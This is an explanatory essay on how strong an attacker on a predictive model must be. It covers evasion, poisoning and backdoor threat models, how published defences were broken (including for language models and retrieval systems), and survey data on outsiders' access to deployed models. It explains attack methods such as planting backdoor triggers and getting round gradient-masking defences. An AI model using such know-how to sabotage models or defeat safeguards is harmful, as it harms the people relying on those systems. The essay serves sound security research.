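# How strong must an attacker be to sabotage a predictive model?

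## What makes an attacker on a predictive model strong or weak?

A predictive model is a program that has learned from data to map an input to a class, a number or a forecast. Examples include spam filters, credit-scoring systems, the software a car uses to recognise stop signs, and programs that estimate tomorrow's electricity demand. All of them make some mistakes by accident, and adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone could cause mistakes on purpose and how to prevent this.

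Research on attacking predictive models began before the present interest in neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), record attacks on spam filters in 2004 and the first known corruption of training data in 2006, against a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Research multiplied after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to compute small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024. Each attack in this literature is shown to succeed when the attacker has certain powers. How much the attack matters outside the laboratory depends on what those powers are.

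### Where an attacker can touch a model

To train a model, a developer collects examples, each an input x with its right answer y, and chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the examples as small as it can, where the loss measures how far the model's answer f(x) is from y. The developer then uses the model on new inputs that have no answers attached. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, note that the standard theory of learning assumes that the training examples and the later inputs come from the same probability distribution. An attacker tries to make that assumption false by changing either the training examples or the later inputs.

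Outsiders can reach the training data if the developer gathers it from the web, from customers or from sensors in public places. The parameters are usually stored on the developer's machines, though a developer who downloads a ready-made model is trusting parameters that came from someone else. Inputs are the most exposed part of many models because outsiders have to supply them. Attackers mostly use outputs to gather information. Ordinary software surrounds the model, fetching and preparing its inputs and acting on its outputs.

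Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, without changing the model. Poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, and the damage may be general or narrow. In an attack from 2008 that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers wrote spam full of words from legitimate e-mail. A filter that trained on it began to treat those words as signs of spam and block good mail. A backdoor is misbehaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first example, from 2017, attackers pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and relabelled those images with a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class.

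### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) lists its usual parts as goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The strategy follows from the other three. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, treats them as the terms of an optimisation problem and the best strategy as its solution.

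Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the property of the system they violate. An attack on availability makes the model useless or too slow for everybody, an attack on integrity makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its data. Sabotage concerns availability and integrity, although stealing a copy of the model through a privacy attack can help the attacker prepare an evasion attack. A goal can also be untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do, or targeted, meaning that the model must output a particular wrong class. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the targeted goal is never easier.

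Researchers classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between. Definitions of white-box access vary. Serban and colleagues require complete knowledge of the model, while the NIST taxonomy also requires knowledge of the training data, which is a much stronger assumption. Two papers can therefore both describe a white-box attack but assume attackers with different knowledge.

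The taxonomy lists six capabilities: control of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code; query access; and "label limit". The last is really a restriction, in which the attacker can submit training examples but somebody else labels them. This happens with malware, where anyone can upload a file to a service that collects suspicious programs, but antivirus tools label it.

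An attacker can easily have knowledge of a model without the capability to manipulate its inputs, or the reverse. A person who downloads a published weather model may know every parameter but be unable to change a single barometer reading, while a spammer controls each word of an e-mail but may know nothing about the filter. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) lists the knowledge and capabilities that the best-studied attacks need. The rows on sabotage are as follows.

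| Attack | Knows training data | Knows inputs in use | Knows parameters | Alters training inputs | Alters training labels | Alters inputs in use | Sees outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, optimised samples | yes | no | sometimes | yes | sometimes | no | no |
| Poisoning, flipped labels | yes | no | sometimes | no | yes | no | no |
| Backdoor | yes | yes | sometimes | yes | sometimes | yes | no |
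| Evasion, white-box | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Evasion, black-box | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | sometimes |

No attack in the table needs everything listed there. The backdoor attack comes closest, because the attacker must plant a trigger during training and present it again later. Vassilev and colleagues identify it as the only kind of attack in the literature that needs control at both stages. Black-box evasion needs the least. The table marks it "sometimes" under outputs because, in a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered input on a surrogate model (their own stand-in for the target) and never queries the target. A "yes" in the table can also overstate how much knowledge an attacker needs. For example, some pictures of the right kind may be enough to attack an image classifier, even if they are not the victim's own.

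The table doesn't show how much access an attacker has. A "yes" under training data could mean control of one example in a thousand or of half the examples, and "sees outputs" could mean ten queries or ten million. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and found that researchers often assume attackers control too much of the training data and can make too many queries.

### The norm-bounded attacker

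Most research on evasion studies one attacker, simple enough to do mathematics with. Let f be the model, x an input that f correctly assigns to class y, and e a small number. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every entry i.

For an image, whose entries are pixel values, this means that the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than e. The size of the largest entry of d is called its max norm, hence the name "norm-bounded". Serban and colleagues describe two other common measures: the number of entries changed, regardless of how much each changed, and the Euclidean length of d. One can also look for the smallest d that changes the model's answer, instead of fixing a limit in advance.

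Suppose a linear model takes an input of 1,000 numbers, called features, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results to get a score. It accepts the input if the score is above zero and rejects it if the score is below zero. A certain input scores 0.8. The attacker wants it rejected and may change each feature by at most 0.1.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so a thousand changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2, and flip the decision. An attacker who knows the weights just as well but controls only ten features can lower the score by only 0.01, to 0.79.

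Another attacker controls all thousand features but doesn't know the weights, so they must guess which way to move each feature. Right and wrong guesses cancel on average, so the expected shift is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03. Flipping the decision by luck would take a shift about 25 times the standard deviation, which has a chance of less than one in 10¹³⁸.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule behind the first calculation. If a linear model has n features with weights of average size m, and e is the bound on the change to each feature, the informed attacker shifts the score by e × m × n. The shift grows with the number of features even though e stays the same, so many invisible changes can add up to a large effect. With 100 features of the same weight, the informed attacker in the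 example would shift the score by only 0.1 and fail. Results on images, which have thousands of pixels, may therefore not apply to models that read a dozen columns of a spreadsheet.

An attacker who knows the model can aim a change to the input, and an aimed change can be much smaller than random noise with the same effect. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for a linear classifier with d input dimensions, random noise must be about √d times as large as the best-aimed change to have the same effect, or about 32 times as large for 1,000 dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 dimensions, in which the model withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the aimed change that defeats it.

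Partial control falls in between. According to the 2016 result, an attacker who can aim freely within a randomly chosen m of the d dimensions needs a change √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. An attacker limited to one per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a change ten times as long.

The ten-feature attacker fits this pattern, and also shows how much the choice of measure matters. To flip the decision, an attacker who controls ten features must move each by 8, while one who controls a thousand need move each by only 0.08. The first change is a hundred times as large as the second by the max norm and ten times as large by Euclidean length, but far smaller by the number of entries altered. Whether control of ten features is a weak position therefore depends on what the features are. A pixel with a range from 0 to 1 cannot move by 8, but the stated income on a loan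 application perhaps can.

An attacker's knowledge can also be partial. If the attacker guesses each sign correctly with probability p, the expected shift in the example is 2p − 1. Guessing 60 per cent of the signs correctly gives an expected shift of 0.2, and the attacker needs a little over 90 per cent to flip the decision reliably. A surrogate model is useful only to the extent that it gets these signs right.

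Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes whether raising each entry of the input would raise or lower the loss, then moves each entry by e in the direction that raises the loss. They tested it on a standard set of handwritten digits with e = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training the network on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped. It still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images wrong, depending on the kind of noise, so a model's tolerance of noise is poor evidence that it can withstand an informed attacker. Training on images altered by the attack cut the error rate to 17.9%.

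### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out how difficult or expensive the change is, whether anybody notices it, and how many attempts fail before one works. These omissions can matter more than the size of e. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports on a team that attacked deployed products with millions of users and had full access to the code and the models. Even with that knowledge, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt. A system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs could therefore defeat an attacker who is all-powerful under the formula.

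The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone can make the change in the real world. Subtracting the wrong amount from one feature of a computer program may produce a set of features that no working program has. Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies which found that methods designed for images produce infeasible inputs for network traffic, because its features constrain one another. A sticker on a road sign has to work from several distances and angles and in changing light. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical attacks on video came close to the attacker's aim in one frame and fell far from it in another.

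The norm-bounded attacker is also too weak in one respect. Someone who can send pixels directly to a cloud service can send a completely different picture and has no reason to respect the bound. Evtimov and colleagues conclude that most relevant adversaries cannot make tiny changes to a model's input and are not limited to tiny changes either. The formula is still useful because it lets researchers compare models by the share of test inputs each classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the bound. But the attacker it describes is hypothetical. Serban and colleagues make the same point about threat models in general, which may be precise and complete yet have no bearing on any real attacker.

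The most serious gap is cost. Apruzzese and colleagues treat it as basic that an attacker with enough resources always succeeds, so security means making attacks more expensive. Grosse and colleagues want to add cost to the threat model, arguing that people attack only when the benefit exceeds it. On this view, an attacker's strength depends on what they stand to gain, and one who would have to spend more to flip a decision than the flipped decision is worth is effectively no threat.

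### The model and the system

So far "success" has meant a wrong output, which is model-level success. The attacker usually wants something more, such as getting spam into the inbox or a car into the wrong lane. System-level success means that the product or machine containing the model does what the attacker wanted, and neither kind guarantees the other.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe the model as one component in a pipeline. Other components capture and prepare its input and process its output before the system acts on it. Some inputs never reach the model. For example, a system that monitors a network for intruders may send traffic that matches a known attack down a separate path that doesn't use machine learning. These other components can protect a weak model, but they can also make a system vulnerable even when its models are good. Evtimov and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities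 in the products they attacked often lay in the hand-written logic that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

The NIST taxonomy deliberately leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. This division is reasonable, but it means the taxonomy doesn't cover someone who breaks into a server and edits the forecasts, even though that thoroughly sabotages the prediction. Any account of an attacker's strength that considers only the model will have the same gap.

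Systems also differ in how much their users can see. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public, as with the driving software OpenPilot, and closed if users can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside, as with Google Translate. They call a system invisible if the people whose behaviour it analyses cannot easily see it operating. For example, an employee on a company network may not know that a model has flagged a connection. If the connection drops an hour later, the cause may be the model, a human analyst or a faulty cable.

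Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need no inside knowledge and use only a system's normal interfaces. But an invisible system may not give its ordinary users any such interface. In the linear example, an attacker who can read the exact score needs 1,001 queries to learn every weight, one for the original input and one for each feature, and can then shift the score by the full 1.0. An attacker who sees no output has to guess, which shifts the score by about 0.03 unless a surrogate model supplies better guesses.

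## Why do researchers assume such strong attackers?

In 2017 and 2018, most of the literature on evasion covered white-box attacks, according to *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers describe attackers' knowledge. Researchers assumed such strong attackers partly on principle and partly because defences that had passed weaker tests kept failing.

### The case for the worst case

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, so the users of a cipher keep only the key secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, starts from the same principle. It lets a defender keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for each input meet both conditions.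 A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A model's parameters are a poor choice of secret by this standard. An attacker who can read exact scores can learn every weight of the linear model in the previous section with only 1,001 queries. Replacing leaked parameters means training a new model, which may well make the same mistakes.

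Attackers may also improve. Apruzzese and colleagues, who criticise much of this research, accept that nobody can rule out powerful adversaries attacking deployed models in future. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything would not need replacing if they do.

Worst-case tests are also useful when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but a deliberate search may find one. If a determined search finds none, that is good evidence that the system won't fail by chance either.

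Finally, a single working attack is enough to defeat a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues conclude that people who propose a defence should try as hard as they can to break it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that particular defence. They see very little value in tests against an attacker who doesn't know the defence is there. Carlini and David Wagner ran such tests in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against that weaker attacker. They later asked other researchers not to cite their paper as support for this kind of test.

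### Defences that fell

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attackers.

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the direction, called the gradient, after each one. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even though images that fool the network still exist.

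Athalye and colleagues got around this by passing the image through such a step as usual, but computing the gradient as if the step were not there. The processed image is close to the original, so the resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations. For defences that changed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences passed the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. For these, they rewrote the problem in different variables so that the gradient no longer had to pass through the chain.

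They kept to the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partially. Under attack, four classified no images correctly, two classified 5% and 9% correctly, and the last classified 55% correctly. Three of the seven papers had combined their defence with training on attacked images, but these figures are for the defence alone. The other two of the nine defences relied on training on attacked images and did not obfuscate gradients. The better of them classified 47% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which an undefended network classifies 95% of unaltered images correctly.

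The researchers who proposed the broken defences had assumed a strong attacker on paper but had not attacked their own work as such an attacker would. The pattern extended beyond one conference. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten methods for detecting attacked inputs, as well as a training method called defensive distillation, and that thirteen more defences were broken later.

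Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a bad test. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result means the white-box attack isn't working properly. Other researchers began to treat the absence of five such signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued that a defence can show none of the signs and still be weak.

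Even the choice of software can make a test too weak. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A developer who used the second library could mistake a fragile model for a robust one.

Recent work on language models has repeated the pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially, and describes the testing of such defences as worse than that of image classifiers a decade earlier. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests a defence that removes chosen entries from a model's vocabulary to hide which data went into training. Attacks are scored by the chance that they rank a true member of the training data above a non-member, so 0.5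 is no better than guessing. A naive attacker scored 0.548 against the defence, while an attacker who knew about it scored 0.694. In *TriShieldRAG*, the attacker defeated a layered defence just by reading its specification, which is the kind of leak that Kerckhoffs' principle anticipates.

I think this history is strong evidence that weak tests mislead, but much weaker evidence that anyone outside research would mount the strong attacks.

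### The case against

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences against small changes to a model's input and asked which real attackers those defences would stop. They sorted attackers by what the altered input must still do and looked for a realistic example of each.

| Requirement on the input | Example |
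|---|---|
| Must look identical to a given input | None found |
| Must keep the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Must not look suspicious to a person | Getting a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Must carry some payload | Spam, malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most of the defence papers assumed something close to the first row. In the other rows, a subtle change may help the attacker but isn't necessary. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, and a malware author has no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious program and alter it as little as possible.

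Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the examples given in the defence papers. The most common was a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports an average error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 5.98% for 12 undefended models and 12.28% for 66 defended ones. At those rates, the attacker would need about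 17 tries on average against the undefended models and about 8 against the defended ones. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the defences may not account for the whole gap.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with this part of the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and carry them over to other models. Inputs made with the fast gradient sign method are a vanishingly small share of all possible inputs, but an attacker can produce them at will.

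An experiment in the same paper shows that a defence may do little against attacks outside the rules its designers had in mind. The best defence on handwritten digits at the time had withstood many attacks under the max norm. Gilmer and colleagues instead drew a line across each image at a random angle, which leaves the digit readable. They used no knowledge of the model or its training data, and needed a median of six queries to find a mistake.

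Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar view from their full-access tests of deployed products. They found that much less sophisticated attacks than those in the literature were more probable and just as hard to defend against. They also drew a different lesson from the broken defences, that researchers had been treating security as a benchmark score. Such a score fixes the attacker's abilities in advance, but real attackers adapt. Like Apruzzese and colleagues, they want designers to increase the resources an attack requires rather than try to make attacks impossible.

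Some of the people who broke the defences share these doubts. In his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked whether the field had any real attacks yet and urged researchers to study real systems with realistic threat models. He noted that people attacking malware detectors have almost no query access, and that norm bounds don't matter there.

### What the papers study

Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% tested only neural networks, 63% were on computer vision and 80% used benchmarks. Only 20% experimented on real machine learning systems, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers certainly exist. Most of the 24 defence papers assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, but a growing number of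 attack papers limited what the attacker knows or how many queries they can make.

The count doesn't describe the whole field, because it leaves out machine learning conferences such as ICLR, where the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had appeared. It also stops in 2021, but Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai made the same complaint in *FRAME* (2025). They argue that existing ways of assessing these threats focus on the technical strength of attacks and overlook where a model is deployed and whether a real attacker could carry out the attack.

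### What passing or failing a test proves

If the attacks a researcher assumes include every attack that real attackers could carry out, a model that withstands all the assumed attacks also withstands all the real ones. This is why robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers with the same limits on the input, but not the reverse. A failure proves less, because the attack that succeeded may be one that no real attacker has the access, skill or motive to carry out.

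Nobody can try every attack in T, so testing gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. The researchers who proposed the broken defences treated this lower bound as an upper bound. A mathematical proof can provide an upper bound, but Fenaux and colleagues note that defences with such proofs often require too much computation to be practical.

The argument also fails if T does not include everything in S. The norm-bounded white-box attacker knows more than most real attackers but can change the input less. For example, the linear model from the previous section has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If an input scores 1.2, an attacker who knows every weight but can move each feature by at most 0.1 can lower the score only to 0.2, so the model passes the test. Another attacker knows nothing about the model but can move each feature by 5. If this attacker chooses each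 direction at random, the score shifts by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.6. Each attempt therefore has about a 22% chance of pushing the score below zero, and the attacker needs four or five attempts on average.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded attacker does not match real threats well. They argue it is still useful because a model that fails against this attacker will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. This is plausible if real attackers can do everything the norm-bounded attacker can. But someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot adjust every pixel in the camera's image, so a model's failure against the norm-bounded attacker doesn't show whether the sticker would work.

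Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen, which neither kind of test can measure. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by c percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by b points on attacked ones. It improves overall accuracy only if attacked inputs make up more than c/(b + c) of the total. Goodfellow, in his dissent, thought it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. The paper's threshold for one defence is 7.1%, so b was about 13 times c. That figure comes from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack would reduce b and raise the threshold.

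Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies, which pay for their own security tests, to deal with more common threats first.

### Does secrecy add anything?

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender shouldn't rely on a secret design. Secrecy can still help, though. In the linear example, an attacker who doesn't know the weights can expect no shift at all. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are worth studying because those are the likely attackers.

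Fenaux and colleagues tested how much it helps a defender to keep one small fact secret, whether the model has any defence. They studied transfer attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker works on a surrogate model and never queries the target. The defender chooses whether the target is defended, and the attacker chooses whether the surrogate is. They ran nine attacks across 181 models on two sets of images, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet. On average, attackers did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. The target's error rates under the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet were as follows.

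| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender has to announce its choice of model, it does best to choose a defended one. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender does best to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time, so that the attacker can't be sure of picking a matching surrogate. The expected error rate is then 36.07%, so announcing the choice raises it by 0.34 percentage points.

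The defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points because of openness in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image set, and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

These effects are small, and they arise partly because the rules of the game require the open defender to commit to one type of model but allow the secretive defender to choose at random. The 21.5% mixture gives an error rate of 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. A defender could therefore publish the mixture, keep only the outcome of each random draw secret, and lose nothing. Carlini and colleagues explicitly allow secrets of this kind, so the result is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle.

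Secrecy protects a model more when the attacker guesses wrong about it. On CIFAR-10, the VNI-FGSM attack raised the average error of defended models from 12.28% to only 15.68% when it used an undefended surrogate, but to 29.47% when it used a defended one. Earlier evaluations had used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look safer than they were. However, an attacker can cause the higher error without learning any secret, by assuming that the target has a defence and using a defended surrogate.

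The study covers only image classifiers and transfer attacks, and it only ever hides one fact about the model. Fenaux and colleagues exclude white-box attacks as unrealistic because companies guard their parameters, and black-box attacks because companies can limit queries. Their results therefore don't measure how well those two protections work, and depend on companies having both in place.

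## How much access do outsiders have to the models that companies run?

Companies can keep a model's parameters secret and limit how often outsiders query it. Grosse and colleagues collected the most detailed evidence on how many do so. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 practitioners which parts of their machine learning projects a third party could access.

### Who answered

Grosse and colleagues advertised their questionnaire on Twitter and LinkedIn, wrote to personal contacts and strangers, and recruited in Slack groups for people who work with machine learning. They didn't pay respondents, and they didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Each respondent answered about a single project. About three quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe, and a third had fewer than 50 employees.

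Only 51.7% of the respondents had models in production. Many of the others were still developing a model or evaluating possible uses, so they had no model that outsiders could have encountered. The survey may therefore understate how much access outsiders have to deployed models.

Blank answers also lower most of the reported percentages, because Grosse and colleagues calculated them out of all 271 people, including the 70 who left part of the questionnaire empty. Sixty-eight people skipped at least one of the four main questions about access. The table shows the common combinations of answers, first as a share of everyone and then as a share of the 203 who answered all four.

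| Submit inputs | See outputs | Know parameters | Reach training data | Share of all 271 | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | 32.8% | 43.8% |
| no | no | no | no | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| yes | no | no | no | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.8% | 2.5% |

If all 68 had allowed outsiders only to submit inputs and see outputs, the figure in the first row would be 58% instead of 33%. Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at about 6%, but that figure is valid only for a random sample, and their sample was made up of volunteers.

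The conditions for white-box evasion held in 4.1% of cases, or 11 projects. Parameters were public in 7.7% of cases, but white-box evasion also requires a way to submit inputs. The conditions for black-box evasion held in 34.6% of cases. Outsiders can therefore usually see less than the attacker with perfect knowledge that most defence papers in Apruzzese and colleagues' count assumed.

Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between outsiders' access and either company size or the respondent's knowledge of security. They suggest that the business model or the application may matter more. This is plausible, since a translation service has to accept text from strangers, while a company that forecasts its own sales has no reason to give outsiders access to its model.

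The answer also depends on who counts as an outsider. Grosse and colleagues counted clients, like employees, as people within the company, and used "third party" to mean anyone at all. A model that every paying customer can query may therefore appear in their survey as closed, even though it is open to any attacker who can buy an account.

### How many queries?

Respondents also estimated how many outputs a third party could get by querying the model over the whole time it was available. Grosse and colleagues compared these estimates with the number of queries that published attacks need, including attacks that steal a copy of a model. A saboteur can use the copy as a surrogate.

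| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – | – |

Most companies in the sample allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or as many as anyone liked. Most of the papers fall in between.

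An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a model that allows unlimited queries, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Adding up the rows shows that 28.9% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, 24.1% allowed at least 1,000 and 16.7% allowed at least 100,000. An attacker who needs 100,000 queries rather than 100 therefore loses less than half of the possible targets.

These figures depend heavily on the companies that set no limit. If all of them introduced a limit of 100 queries, an attack that needs 1,000 could be used against only 8.5% of the sample. Grosse and colleagues therefore advise researchers to aim for attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, and warn against basing a security assessment on a setting that can easily change.

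The row for "none" seems to include companies that allow a handful of queries, because the lowest answer on Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire was "fewer than 10". A handful can be enough for an attack, as it was for Gilmer and colleagues' random lines on handwritten digits. Elsewhere in the paper, Grosse and colleagues report that 48.1% of the models could not be queried, instead of 36.5%. The two figures have different numbers of missing replies, so they probably come from different questions.

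An attacker who can query a model may still not succeed by making small changes to an input. Just over half of the respondents used inputs with 10 to 1,000 features. In the linear example from the first section, the informed attacker succeeded with 1,000 features but failed with 100. 37.8% of respondents worked with an expert in the subject of their data, such as a doctor on a medical project. An attacker may need similar expertise to know which changes to a patient's record are plausible.

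The survey also doesn't show how much an attacker learns from each query. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask whether companies hide their models' confidence scores, but dropped the question after trials because it was too specific for some kinds of model. An attacker who sees an exact score learns much more than one who sees only "accepted" or "rejected".

### Training data and its sources

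Outsiders could directly access the training data in 18 projects (6.6%). In 4.7% of projects, they could also submit inputs to the finished model, which most backdoor attacks require.

Many more companies train on data that outsiders can alter before the company collects it. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked what share of the training data came from public sources. These are the answers from respondents who had said their training data was closed to third parties.

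| Training data from public sources | Share of respondents with closed data |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 1% to 5% | 6.6% |
| 5% to 10% | 9.1% |
| 10% to 15% | 4.1% |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% |
| 50% to 75% | 7.4% |
| Over 75% | 10.0% |

At least 42% of this group took 1% or more of their data from public sources. Including the 18 projects whose data was open, about 100 of the 271 projects (37%) gave an outsider some possible route to the training data.

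Grosse and colleagues compared the share of training data that respondents took from public sources with the share that researchers assume an attacker can alter. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier literature survey, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and three altered more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 altered between 10% and 30% and the rest altered less. Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10.7% of all respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Most took none, a little or a great deal.

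This comparison has two weaknesses. The questionnaire offered no answer between 15% and 25%, so the middle range may look emptier than it is. More importantly, the public share of a company's data is only an upper limit on what an attacker can alter. A company may take 80% of its data from the web, but nobody controls all the websites it uses. An attack that alters 20% of this company's data is possible in principle, but the attacker would have to control a quarter of what the company collects from the web.

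The public share therefore overstates the attacker's power, perhaps by a large factor. It also does not reflect the checks a company runs on public data, which Grosse and colleagues did not measure. The exposure is most serious for attacks that need very little data, and a later section covers how little can be enough.

### Models from elsewhere

Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned a model that somebody else had trained, meaning they continued its training on their own data. Only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model before a company downloads it doesn't need access to the company's training data. Of the 32 backdoor papers, 12 studied fine-tuning, so researchers have not neglected this route.

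Fine-tuning also makes secrecy harder to judge. A company can truthfully answer that nobody outside knows its model's parameters, even if it started from a model that anyone can download. An attacker can download the same starting model and use it as a surrogate for the company's. The survey doesn't show how many of the fine-tuned models started from a public one, or how closely they resembled it.

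Attackers can also reach a model indirectly through software libraries. 88.8% of respondents used open-source code to develop their models, and researchers have shown that a manipulated library can interfere with training. But the attacker must first get the manipulated version onto the developer's machine, which is an ordinary software attack.

### Models on customers' devices

For an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners why they considered particular attacks relevant or irrelevant. One respondent was not worried about model theft because the model would probably run on "edge devices", such as phones or cameras, and attackers would know the model anyway.

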